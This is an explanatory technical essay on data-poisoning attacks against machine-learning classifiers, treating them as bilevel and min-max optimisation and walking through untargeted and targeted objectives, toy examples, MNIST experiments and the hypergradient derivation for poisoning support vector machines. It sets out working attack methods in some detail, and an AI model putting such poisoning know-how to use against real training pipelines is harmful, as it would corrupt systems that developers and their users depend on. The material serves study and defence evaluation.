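# Data poisoning as min-max and bilevel optimisation: general damage versus a chosen wrong output

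## Poisoning as two nested optimisation problems

Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the machine-learning model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers can do this because developers scrape data from the web, collect it from users and buy it from third parties, and nobody can check every item by hand. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes an early case from 2008, in which researchers attacked the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam that contains many words typical of legitimate mail. After the filter is retrained with these messages labelled as spam, it gives legitimate mail a higher spam score.

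In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model without changing the model or its training data. Poisoning changes the model itself and may not require altering any later input. A backdoor attack alters both the training data and later inputs. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to the training data, then adds the same pattern to any input they want the model to misclassify.

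Data poisoning can be written as one optimisation problem inside another. The learner, the person or organisation that trains the model, solves the inner problem, and the attacker solves the outer one, taking the learner's solution into account.

### The learner's side

A training set $D$ is a list of examples, each with features $x$ (the pixels of an image, the words of an email) and a label $y$ (the correct answer). The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $\theta$. A loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Training is the search for the $\theta$ that minimises the loss on the training set, usually plus a term that penalises extreme parameter values.

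Low loss on the training set does not guarantee good answers on new inputs, so learners also measure the loss on examples kept out of training, called held-out validation data, $D_{\text{val}}$. In poisoning research, the attacker uses this data too, as a stand-in for the inputs the model will receive later, and this seems to work. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), a paper on general solution methods, includes poisoning as one test problem. The attacker raised a regression model's loss on a known validation set, and the poisoning remained effective on a separate test set, on average over five instances with 100 training points each.

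### What the attacker may change

Someone with no access to the learner's files can still add examples, for instance by posting them where a scraper will find them. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, regard this as more realistic than changing examples the learner already holds, which normally requires a break-in. They allow one exception, in which the "attacker" is a data owner who protects the data by altering all of it before release so that nobody can usefully train on it.

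The attacker may change features, labels or both by either route. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "label-flip attack" when only the labels change. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct and the attacker changes the features so slightly that the example still appears to match its label.

A poisoning budget limits what the attacker can do. Part of the budget is the number of poisoned examples, which Lu and colleagues set as a share of the clean data, $|D_p| = \varepsilon |D|$. With 1,000 clean examples and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the attacker adds 30, or about 2.9 per cent of the 1,030 training examples. The budget may also limit the change to each example. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, let the attacker introduce $m$ examples and require $\lVert x'_j - x_j \rVert_p \le \epsilon$, so that each poisoned $x'_j$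 stays within a fixed distance of a clean original $x_j$. (This $\epsilon$ is a distance, not the share above.) Other set-ups limit the total change. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization*, the attacker may alter the response (the number to be predicted) at every training point, but a single allowance $c$ covers all the alterations together. Goldblum and colleagues combine such conditions into one set $\mathcal{C}$ of permitted poisons.

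### The general problem

With $D_p$ for the poisoned data, and in notation close to that of Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, the attacker's task is

$$
\operatorname*{opt}_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; L_{\text{out}}\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big)
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\theta^*(D_p) \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\theta} \; L_{\text{in}}(D \cup D_p,\, \theta).
$$

The right-hand part is the inner problem. $L_{\text{in}}$ is the training loss, $D \cup D_p$ is the clean data joined with the poisoned data, and "arg min" stands for the parameter values at which that loss is lowest. The learner reaches one of these, $\theta^*$, and a different $D_p$ generally gives a different $\theta^*$. The left-hand part is the outer problem. $L_{\text{out}}$ is the attacker's objective, evaluated on the trained model, and "opt" means maximise or minimise, depending on the aim.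 An attacker who wants general damage maximises the loss on $D_{\text{val}}$, while a different aim needs a different $L_{\text{out}}$. If the attacker changes existing examples instead of adding new ones, the originals are removed from $D$ and the altered versions go into $D_p$. A problem is called bilevel when the value of its outer part depends on the solution of its inner part, as it does here.

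A toy case shows the machinery. Let the clean training data be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and let the "model" be a single number $\theta$ that should lie close to them. The learner minimises the sum of squared distances, which makes $\theta^*$ the average, here 2. The attacker may add one number $p$ between 0 and 10, and the validation set holds the single value 2. After training on all four numbers,

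$$
\theta^*(p) = \frac{6+p}{4}, \qquad
L_{\text{out}} = \big(2-\theta^*(p)\big)^2 = \Big(\frac{p-2}{4}\Big)^2 .
$$

An attacker who wants to cause damage does best with $p = 10$, which moves $\theta^*$ to 4 and raises the validation loss from 0 to 4.

The attacker in this example does not directly change $\theta$ or the validation value. The poison enters $L_{\text{in}}$ directly but affects $L_{\text{out}}$ only because the learner trains on it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, make the same point about the general problem: the attacker's objective depends on the poison implicitly, through the parameters of the poisoned model. To judge a candidate $D_p$ exactly, the attacker therefore has to train a model on it. With $\theta$ held fixed, the derivative of $L_{\text{out}}$ with respect to $D_p$ is zero, so the attacker needs the derivative through training. A one-line formula gives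 this derivative in the toy case, but there is no such formula for a neural network.

Goldblum and colleagues hold that data poisoning in general is a bilevel problem, and that methods not explicitly formulated this way are heuristics for solving one. This seems to describe the attacker's goal correctly, but it gives little indication of which method will work.

### Three problems that go by the name "min-max"

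The literature uses "min-max" and "minimax" loosely, for problems with different properties. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), for example, treats poisoning as a bilevel problem and cites work from 2021 that studies the same kind of classifier and models the attack as a "minimax bilevel" problem.

The usual attack on accuracy is a bilevel problem in which the learner minimises loss on $D \cup D_p$ while the attacker maximises loss on $D_{\text{val}}$. Because these are different functions, the attacker's gain need not equal the learner's loss, which makes the game non-zero-sum.

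In a strict min-max problem both players act on one function. Suppose the attacker's score is the training loss itself, $L_{\text{in}}(D \cup D_p, \theta)$. At $\theta^*$ this score is by definition the lowest value the learner can reach, so the side condition dissolves and the whole problem fits on one line:

$$
\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{in}}(D \cup D_p,\, \theta).
$$

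This is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses. Lu and colleagues note that this lets an algorithm work on the outer problem directly, but that a high loss on the joined data need not mean a high loss on clean data. In the toy case with $p = 10$, the attacker's own point contributes 36 of the shared loss of 50.

The problem is clearer if the learner minimises the sum of distances instead of squared distances, so that $\theta^*$ is a median. With $p = 3$, the shared loss is 3, and any $\theta$ from 2 to 3 achieves it. Moving $p$ to 10 raises the shared loss to 10, which makes the attack more than three times as strong by the strict min-max measure, yet the same values of $\theta$ remain best. The strict form is still worth studying because it is easier to solve and, under some conditions, yields guarantees.

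A min-min problem has two minimisations. It arises when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and so minimises the distance to it. If the toy attacker wants $\theta^*$ to be 3, it minimises $(\theta^*-3)^2$, which $p = 6$ brings to zero. Zhao and colleagues use "min-min" for this targeted case. Their printed formula has "arg max" in the outer line, but their explanation describes a minimisation. The two functions being minimised differ here, so the problem is still bilevel, and one cannot simply minimise both at once.

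The attacker and learner can also minimise the same function, $\min_{\theta} \min_{D_p} L_{\text{in}}(D_p, \theta)$, in which case the order of the two minimisations does not affect the value. The attacker then helps the learner reach a low training loss. Lu and colleagues give this form for one method of making "unlearnable" data, where the attacker alters every training image so that the model learns to link the alterations to the labels.

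### A game in which the attacker moves first

The nested structure can be modelled as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics that dates from 1934. A leader commits to a move, and a follower then makes the best reply to it, which the leader takes into account when choosing the move. In poisoning, the attacker leads by fixing $D_p$, and the learner follows by training. The learner need not know it is in a game, because ordinary training is already the best reply as measured by $L_{\text{in}}$.

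Which side leads depends on the situation. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) puts poisoning among the cases in which the learner follows, and contrasts it with strategic classification, where the learner publishes a model first and the people being classified adjust their data in response. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) also has the defender commit to a model first and the attacker respond after seeing it. Biggio and Roli describe a related order in robust optimisation, a defence against evasion, where the learner solves the outer minimisation problem and an imagined attacker solves the inner one, raising the training loss as far as a bounded change to the data allows. This is the strict form with "min" and "max" exchanged. The exchange can change the value, since $\max\min$ is never greater than $\min\max$ and may be smaller.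 Lu and colleagues consider both orders realistic for poisoning, depending on whether the defender is aware of the threat, and report that the order significantly affects their results.

The game's outcome is not fully determined when the follower has several equally good replies. In the median example with $p = 10$, $\theta = 2$ and $\theta = 3$ give the same training loss, but a learner who settles on $\theta = 2$ has no validation error, while one who settles on $\theta = 3$ is off by 1. The optimistic convention assumes that ties are broken in the leader's favour, and the pessimistic convention assumes the opposite. The choice matters for neural networks, where many parameter settings may fit the training data about equally well and the one a learner gets depends on the details of training.

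A more general objection to modelling security as a game is that real attackers follow no agreed rules and may pursue objectives quite different from those in the equations. Biggio and Roli raise it about game-theoretic defences against evasion, and it also applies to poisoning. A solution of the bilevel problem describes what an attacker with this $L_{\text{out}}$ and this budget would do, but a real attacker may have a different objective.

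### What the attacker knows

To predict $\theta^*(D_p)$, the attacker has to know the clean training data, the kind of model, its loss and the training method. Papers on poisoning commonly assume the attacker knows all of this, and call the attack white-box or perfect-knowledge. Few outsiders would know this much, but Biggio and Roli defend the assumption as a worst-case evaluation that gives an empirical upper bound on the harm. A defence that withstands such an attack does not depend on secrecy, and Cinà and colleagues find the assumption particularly helpful for testing defences.

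The word "bound" is justified only if the attacker has found the best $D_p$ in $\mathcal{C}$, which nobody can confirm for most models. Finding a good but not optimal $D_p$ shows that at least that much damage is possible, but another attacker with the same knowledge and a better algorithm might do more.

Attacks differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Lu and colleagues reserve "perfect knowledge" for an attacker who also has the test data. They study one who knows the training data, the model and the training procedure but must use validation data instead. An attacker with only the training data cannot write down the inner problem, so cannot use bilevel methods and has few options beyond flipping labels, which Lu and colleagues found often fails against deep networks. An attacker between these two trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's, on similar data, solves the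 bilevel problem against it, and hopes the poison will also work on the real model. According to Cinà and colleagues, most poisoning attacks without inside knowledge of the victim's system have used this approach.

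## How the attacker's objective selects general damage or a chosen error

An attacker who can predict $\theta^*(D_p)$ must still decide what the trained model should get wrong. In the bilevel problem, that decision affects only the outer objective, $L_{\text{out}}$, because the learner trains the same way whatever the attacker wants.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the model to make as many errors as possible, on any inputs. The attacker takes validation data with its true labels and looks for the poison that gives the trained model the highest loss on it:

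$$
\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; L\big(D_{\text{val}},\, \theta^*(D_p)\big).
$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an input $x_t$, such as a particular photograph, and an adversarial label $y_{\text{adv}}$, the wrong answer that the model should give for it. The attacker then looks for the poison that gives the lowest loss on this one pair:

$$
\min_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; L\big(\{(x_t, y_{\text{adv}})\},\, \theta^*(D_p)\big).
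$$

In both cases $\theta^*(D_p)$ comes from the same inner problem.

The two formulas differ in the inputs on which the attacker scores the model, the labels, and the direction of the optimisation. The labels determine the direction, because an attacker who scores the model against true labels wants a high loss, while one who scores it against chosen wrong labels wants a low loss.

The untargeted form is still in use. The regression attack in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization* is designed to cause many generic errors, enough to eventually amount to a denial of service.

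### Why some accounts reverse the words

Whether an attack is described as maximising or minimising depends on the quantity in the objective. General damage comes from raising the loss on true labels, which usually lowers accuracy. To cause a chosen error, the attacker lowers the loss on an adversarial label, which raises the model's confidence in it. An author who scores these same attacks by accuracy or confidence will therefore describe general damage as minimising accuracy and a chosen error as maximising confidence.

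*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) writes both problems as maximisations of an attacker's score $\mathcal{A}$. For general damage, the score is $\mathcal{A} = L(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*)$. For chosen errors, it is $\mathcal{A} = -L(D'_{\text{val}}, \theta^*)$, where $D'_{\text{val}}$ contains the same inputs as $D_{\text{val}}$ with labels chosen by the attacker. Maximising this negated loss is the same as minimising the loss. Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote the paper, use the same convention in their survey. In the algorithm, the attacker computes a gradient in the same way but moves the poisoned example in the opposite direction.

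Zhao and colleagues print an "arg max" in their "min-min" problem. Without a minus sign, it selects the poison that makes the model least likely to give $y_{\text{adv}}$, which is the reverse of the attack they describe.

Mehra and Hamm (2019) use both minimisation and maximisation in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*. In the main text, the attacker minimises loss on images that the model is meant to get wrong, which makes sense only if those images carry the attacker's labels. The appendix uses maximisation for general damage and minimisation for a chosen error.

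The labels used in the loss are therefore a safer guide to the attacker's goal than the name of the problem. The problem used to make "unlearnable" data, for example, is a true "min-min" but causes general damage rather than a chosen error.

### Which inputs, and which errors

The word "targeted" often covers two properties of an attack that Muñoz-González and colleagues separate. They use "attack specificity" for whether the attacker wants errors on a particular set of inputs or on any inputs. They introduced the term "error specificity" for whether the attacker requires a chosen wrong class (error-specific) or accepts any wrong class (error-generic). Combining the two properties gives four objectives.

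| | Any error (error-generic) | A chosen error (error-specific) |
|---|---|---|
| **All inputs** | Maximise the loss on all validation inputs with their true labels | Minimise the loss on all validation inputs with chosen wrong labels |
| **Chosen inputs** | Maximise the loss on the chosen inputs with their true labels | Minimise the loss on the chosen inputs with adversarial labels |

The untargeted formula is at the top left of the table and the targeted formula is at the bottom right. The top right covers goals such as making a digit reader report every digit as the next one up. The bottom left covers goals such as making a face-recognition system mistake a certain person for anybody else. The columns differ in both the labels and the direction of optimisation, while the rows differ only in the inputs.

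With two classes, each input has only one wrong answer, so the columns describe the same errors. Earlier work on poisoning considered only two-class models, which may be why the distinction came late. The terminology is still unsettled. Muñoz-González and colleagues call everything in the bottom row targeted, and note that an earlier paper on evasion used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" to distinguish the columns.

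Zhao and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that misleads the model on specific samples while preserving its general performance. The formula with a single pair $(x_t, y_{\text{adv}})$ does not require general performance to be preserved, so a model that gave $y_{\text{adv}}$ for every input would achieve a perfect score. A small poisoning budget and the clean data usually prevent this, since training on the clean data still pushes the model towards correct answers on other inputs.

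An attacker who does not want to rely on that can write normal behaviour into the objective. In the formulation of Muñoz-González and colleagues, $D'_{\text{val}}$ may keep the true labels of most inputs and change only those of the chosen ones. Every label in the set is then an answer the attacker wants, so minimising the loss on it targets both the chosen error and normal behaviour on the other inputs. If only one label in 1,000 differs, however, the chosen input has a thousandth of the weight in the average loss, and the attacker would probably have to give it more.

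The same paper illustrates both columns with an artificial data set of three classes and a single poisoned point labelled "blue". In the error-generic version, the attacker moves the point to raise the validation loss. In the error-specific version, the attacker wants the model to classify red points as blue while leaving the other classes alone, and moves the point to lower the loss on the relabelled set. The researchers mapped both the loss and the share of wrong answers for each position of the poisoned point, and concluded that the loss approximated the error well.

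### When the two objectives agree

The two objectives sometimes have the same solution. Suppose a classifier gives each class a probability, and the loss on an example is $-\log$ of the probability of its label (the natural logarithm, here and below). With one input and two classes, if the true label has probability $p$, the adversarial label has probability $1-p$. Maximising the true-label loss, $-\log p$, and minimising the adversarial-label loss, $-\log(1-p)$, both require making $p$ as small as possible. Two attackers with these objectives and the same permitted poisons therefore choose the same poison.

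They may still take different routes to it. The slopes of the two losses with respect to $p$ have sizes $1/p$ and $1/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$, where the model is confidently right, these are about 1.1 and 10, so a small change in $p$ changes the adversarial-label loss nine times as much as the other loss. At $p = 0.1$ the two values swap. The targeted objective is therefore steep at the start and flattens as the attack succeeds, while the untargeted objective becomes steeper.

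With three classes, the solutions can differ. Suppose that the input is a picture of a cat, the adversarial label is "dog", and the remaining class is "fox". The attacker can choose between two poisons, which lead to these probabilities after training:

| | Cat (true) | Dog (adversarial) | Fox | True-label loss | Adversarial-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 3.00 | 1.90 |
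| Poison B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.51 |

An attacker who maximises the true-label loss picks A, and the model answers "fox", while one who minimises the adversarial-label loss picks B, and the model answers "dog". Lowering the probability of the right answer does not determine which wrong answer gains it. Biggio and Roli show the same difference for evasion attacks. When any error will do, the attacker moves the input towards the nearest competing class, but a chosen error may require moving it towards a class farther away.

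Even with two classes, the objectives can also favour different poisons when there is more than one validation input. Suppose there are two. One poison leaves each true label with probability 0.4, so the model gets both inputs wrong. Another leaves the true labels with probabilities 0.9 and 0.05, so the model gets only one wrong, but very confidently. The summed true-label loss is 1.83 for the first poison and 3.10 for the second, so an attacker who maximises this loss chooses the second, which causes fewer errors. If the attacker instead flips both labels and minimises the loss, the sums are 1.02 and 2.35, so the attacker chooses the first.

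This happens because $-\log p$ has no upper limit, so one very confident error can add more to the loss than several narrow ones. An attack can therefore be very effective at raising validation loss but less effective at raising the error rate.

### A model with one parameter

The effect of the direction is easiest to see in a model that consists of one number. Let nine clean training values all be 0, and let the attacker add one value $z$ between $-10$ and $10$. The learner again minimises squared error, so the fitted parameter is the mean of the ten values:

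$$
\theta^* = \frac{9 \cdot 0 + z}{10} = \frac{z}{10}.
$$

This model can show what happens when the attacker aims for a particular wrong value instead of just pushing the output away from the truth. Because it has a single output and no inputs, it cannot represent an attack that affects one input and spares the rest.

The correct value is 0, so an untargeted attacker maximises

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta^*)^2 = \frac{z^2}{200}.
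$$

The loss reaches its maximum of 0.5 at both ends of the permitted range, $z = 10$ and $z = -10$, where $\theta^*$ is $1$ and $-1$. To find these points step by step, the attacker needs the hypergradient, the derivative of the objective with respect to the poison, including the poison's effect on the trained parameter. Here it is the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta^*$, which is $\theta^*$, times the derivative of $\theta^*$ with respect to $z$, which is $1/10$. Since $\theta^* = z/10$, the hypergradient is $z/100$.

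This derivative is zero at $z = 0$, even though that is the least harmful choice available. An attacker who starts there, with a copy of a clean value, and follows the gradient never moves. Starting at $z = 1$ or $z = -1$ instead leads to 10 or $-10$ respectively, with the slope getting steeper all the way. A zero gradient therefore doesn't show that an attack is strong, and the starting point can decide which of several solutions the attacker reaches. Muñoz-González and colleagues start their experiments from copies of training examples with changed labels, so the poison already conflicts with the clean data before any optimisation.

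Now suppose that the attacker wants the model to output 0.4. The problem becomes

$$
\min_{-10 \le z \le 10} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{z}{10} - 0.4\Big)^2 ,
$$

and $z = 4$ solves it exactly, with a loss of 0. The derivative is $(\theta^* - 0.4)/10$, which shrinks as the attacker approaches the solution from either side. A more extreme poison would be worse for this attacker: at $z = 10$ the output overshoots to 1 and the loss is 0.18.

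The attacker cannot reach a target of 1.5. The best choice is $z = 10$, which brings the output only to 1 and leaves a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.5)^2 = 0.125$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $-0.05$ there, so a larger $z$ would lower the loss if the attacker could use one. This choice of $z$ is also one of the two solutions of the untargeted problem. When the target lies beyond every output the attacker can achieve, the best attack moves the output as far as possible towards it.

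So the solution to the untargeted problem lies on the boundary, while the targeted problem aims at a particular point that may be unreachable. Without limits on $z$, the untargeted loss would grow without limit and the problem would have no solution, whereas the target of 0.4 would still require $z = 4$. Such limits are a normal part of the formulation. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) states the untargeted problem for one poisoned example with lower and upper bounds on its features. In the one-parameter model, these bounds entirely determine the damage. The strict min-max version would also have its solution on the boundary.

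In larger models, the untargeted loss may have peaks inside the permitted region, so harmful examples need not all sit at its extremes. Biggio and Roli illustrate an attack on a linear classifier in which the poisoned points follow the gradient to a local optimum, which is better than nearby points but not necessarily the best available.

An unreachable target may become reachable with more poisoned examples. In the example, two are enough, because the mean of the eleven values is $(z_1 + z_2)/11$, and setting both poisoned values to 8.25 gives 1.5. Suya and colleagues (2021) studied how many are needed in the more general case where the attacker aims at a complete target model. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* reports that they constructed attacks that converge to attainable targets under certain assumptions, and derived a lower bound on the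 number of poisoned examples needed to reach a target. An untargeted attack has no such threshold, since any increase in loss counts as progress.

### Both objectives on handwritten digits

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the two objectives on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The victim was multiclass logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single layer of weights, and each run used 1,000 clean training images. In the error-generic test, the attacker added up to 60 poisoned images, less than 6 per cent of the training data. The error rate almost doubled, and it rose by similar amounts for most digits, although the digit 5 was easier to attack than some others.

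In the error-specific test, the attacker wanted the model to read eights as threes. The attacker used a validation set containing only eights, all relabelled as threes, and added up to 40 poisoned images. With less than 4 per cent poison, the error rate on eights rose from about 20 to about 50 per cent, and most of the misread eights were classified as threes. Errors on threes increased slightly. The attacker had expressed no preference about other digits, so the researchers classed this as an availability attack, even though it concentrated on one kind of input. An availability attack interferes with a system's normal operation.

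Mehra and Hamm used these two tests to compare methods for solving bilevel problems. They ran two methods, Penalty and ApproxGrad, on both objectives. Penalty, which is their own, optimises the poison and the model's parameters together, adding a growing penalty for parameters at which training would not have converged. ApproxGrad computes an approximate hypergradient by solving a system of linear equations. For comparison, they copied the results of Muñoz-González and colleagues, whose method they label RMD (reverse-mode differentiation). RMD computes the hypergradient by working backwards through the steps of training.

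The experiments also included a baseline with no optimisation, in which the attacker took images from the validation set and changed their labels. For general damage, the attacker chose the new labels at random. For the chosen error, the attacker labelled threes as eights and eights as threes. The poisoned images in the optimised attacks also had fixed labels, but the attacker could alter their pixels with no limit on the distance from the original image.

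The first table shows the poisoned model's accuracy on clean test images in the untargeted test, where lower accuracy is better for the attacker. The model scored 87 per cent when trained on clean data.

| Poison | Label flipping | RMD | ApproxGrad | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.7 | 85 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| 2% | 86.2 | 83 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| 3% | 85.2 | 82 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| 4% | 84.9 | 81 | 71.9 | 72.7 |
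| 5% | 84.4 | 80 | 68.7 | 69.5 |
| 6% | 84.6 | 79 | 66.9 | 67.6 |

The second gives the percentage of test eights that the poisoned model read as threes, where higher is better for the attacker.

| Poison | Label flipping | RMD | ApproxGrad | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8 | 10 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| 2% | 12.1 | 15 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| 3% | 18.4 | 25 | 52.8 | 51.4 |
| 4% | 24.4 | 35 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
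| 5% | 30.4 | – | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| 6% | 32.9 | – | 71.5 | 70.0 |

The numbers are means of five runs, except in the RMD columns. Standard deviations were below 2 points in the untargeted test but reached 4.4 in the targeted one, so the small differences between ApproxGrad and Penalty mean little. The larger gap between these two methods and RMD is harder to interpret because the RMD results came from different random selections of data and different starting images. One of Penalty's settings also differed between the two objectives, but this probably had little effect. When Mehra and Hamm varied it in the untargeted test with 60 poisoned images, accuracy stayed between 67.6 and 68.2 per cent.

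The RMD success rate of 35 per cent at 4 per cent poison is compatible with the error rate of about 50 per cent in the original experiment because the two figures belong to different columns of the two-by-two table. The error rate counts eights classified as any other digit, while the success rate counts only eights classified as threes.

The results for the two objectives also need careful comparison, because their percentages are measured over different sets of images. At 6 per cent poison, the untargeted Penalty attack lowered overall accuracy by about 19 points, while the targeted version made the model read 70 per cent of eights as threes. Eights were a tenth of the targeted test set, about 500 of 5,000 images, so 70 per cent of them is about 350 images, or 7 per cent of the whole set. The higher percentage therefore doesn't show that the chosen error was much easier to cause. With the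 same number of poisoned examples, the targeted attacker caused fewer errors but concentrated them on the eights it wanted misread.

Label flipping worked much better for causing a chosen error than for general damage. Changing labels at random lowered the model's accuracy by less than 3 points at every level of poison, but exchanging the labels of threes and eights eventually made it misread a third of the eights as threes. This is probably because the effects of random labels partly cancel out, whereas the exchanged labels all affect the boundary between two digits. Optimisation improved on label flipping for both objectives.

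These early experiments used a simple model and very little training data. Their targeted test also aimed at a whole class, so the attacker optimised the poison on one set of eights and needed it to work on other eights. An attacker who wants a single known image misread can optimise for that image directly. Neural networks may also behave differently. When Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones in an untargeted test with three digits, logistic regression's error rate rose from 2 to 4.3 per cent, but a small convolutional neural network's hardly changed.

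## A support vector machine poisoned with crafted points

Muñoz-González and colleagues extended an earlier attack on two-class classifiers by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012). That attack was meant to cause general damage, and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* showed that a single well-placed training example could do a lot of damage. Biggio and colleagues could write down the hypergradient exactly because training a support vector machine is a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one.

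A support vector machine (SVM) sorts inputs into two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, by the sign of a score $f(x)$. In the simplest version, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ is an offset. Training looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and a constant $C$ sets the penalty for examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Only these examples and those exactly on the margin's edge, together called the support vectors, affect where the boundary lies.

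### One poisoned image

The attacker adds one example with features $x_p$ and a fixed label $y_p$, and looks for the features that do the most harm:

$$
\max_{x_p} \; \sum_{(x_k, y_k) \in D_{\text{val}}} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f(x_k)\big),
$$

where $f$ is the score of the SVM after training on $D$ and the poisoned example. The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a validation example that lies outside the margin on the correct side, and grows steadily as the example moves the other way. This is the untargeted objective with the hinge loss as $L$.

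The attacker starts by copying a training example and giving it the other class's label. The attacker then retrains the SVM, computes the hypergradient, moves the copied point a small fixed distance in that direction, and repeats until the validation loss nearly stops rising. The method also works with kernels, which replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, allowing curved boundaries.

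Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on artificial data with two features, so they could retrain the SVM with the attack point at positions throughout a square and map the loss. With a straight boundary, the attack moved the point to a corner of the permitted region, because the loss keeps growing as the point moves away. With a curved boundary, the point stopped inside the square at a peak in the loss, where the error rate was also the highest in that area.

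The main experiment used three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each linear SVM was trained on 100 images. The attacker had 500 validation images, and the researchers measured the damage on about 2,000 test images per digit. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The lower figures come from the start of the attack, when the training data already contained the copied image with its wrong label, so the increase is due to the changes in the pixels, not the label.

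Some of these changes are easy to recognise. The lower stroke of a 7 labelled "1" straightened, the bottom of a 9 labelled "8" became rounder, and a 4 labelled "0" gained a ring of noise around its outer edge.

Adding more poisoned images raised the error, though results varied a lot between runs, probably because the data sets were small. Validation error was generally higher than test error. Biggio and colleagues also attribute this to sample size, but Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that validation error is a biased measure because the attacker optimises the poison to raise it.

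The attacker in these experiments knows the training data and chooses the label of the poisoned example. Biggio and colleagues call the assumption that the attacker controls the label an important practical limitation. For instance, a spammer can send any message, but the recipients decide whether to mark it as spam.

### Deriving the hypergradient

To improve the poison, the attacker needs to know how the trained parameters respond to a small change in it. Muñoz-González and colleagues give a general derivation that covers the earlier attacks on convex models. They replace the inner problem by its optimality condition, which for a smooth training loss is that the slope at the minimum is zero:

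$$
\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(D \cup D_p,\, \theta^*) = 0 .
$$

If the attacker changes $D_p$ slightly and the learner retrains, $\theta^*$ moves, but the slope at the new $\theta^*$ is zero again. The total change in the slope is therefore zero. Part of that change comes from the new data and part from the movement of the parameters, so

$$
\nabla_{D_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}} + \Big(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial D_p}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{in}} = 0 .
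$$

Solving for the unknown derivative gives

$$
\Big(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial D_p}\Big)^{\!\top} = -\,\big(\nabla_{D_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}\big)\big(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{in}}\big)^{-1},
$$

and the chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

$$
\frac{dL_{\text{out}}}{dD_p} = \nabla_{D_p} L_{\text{out}} - \big(\nabla_{D_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}\big)\big(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{in}}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}} .
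$$

The formula has four ingredients:

- $\nabla_{D_p} L_{\text{out}}$ is the poison's direct effect on the attacker's objective, with the parameters held fixed. It is usually zero, because the attacker scores the model on clean data.
- $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}$ is the effect of each parameter on the attacker's objective.
- $\nabla_{D_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}$ is the poison's effect on the slope of the training loss, or how hard a change in the poison pushes on each parameter.
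- $(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{in}})^{-1}$ converts that push into a movement. It is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the training loss curves. In a steep valley the parameters need to move only a little before the slope is zero again, while in a flat one they move a long way.

The minus sign is there because parameters move in the direction that lowers the training objective. If the new poison makes the objective's slope positive at the old $\theta^*$, the new minimum lies at a smaller $\theta$.

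We can check the formula on the one-parameter model with nine clean zeros and one poisoned value $z$. Its training loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(9\theta^2 + (\theta - z)^2\big)$, which has slope $10\theta - z$. The derivative of this slope is $-1$ with respect to $z$ and $10$ with respect to $\theta$, so the formula gives $d\theta^*/dz = -(-1)/10 = 1/10$, which matches the minimiser $\theta^* = z/10$. Zhao and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign, which would give $-1/10$ here and lead an attacker to move the poison back towards the clean data.

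The hinge loss has a kink, so the SVM needs a variant of this argument. Biggio and colleagues start from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the zero-slope condition to problems with constraints. These conditions sort the training examples into three groups: those on the edge of the margin, those inside it or on the wrong side, and those safely outside. As long as no example changes group, the solution moves smoothly with the poison, and the attacker can differentiate the equations for the examples on the edge. The attacker takes small steps to keep the examples in their groups. The attack can stall if the poisoned point moves into the safe group, where it has no effect on the boundary and its hypergradient is zero.

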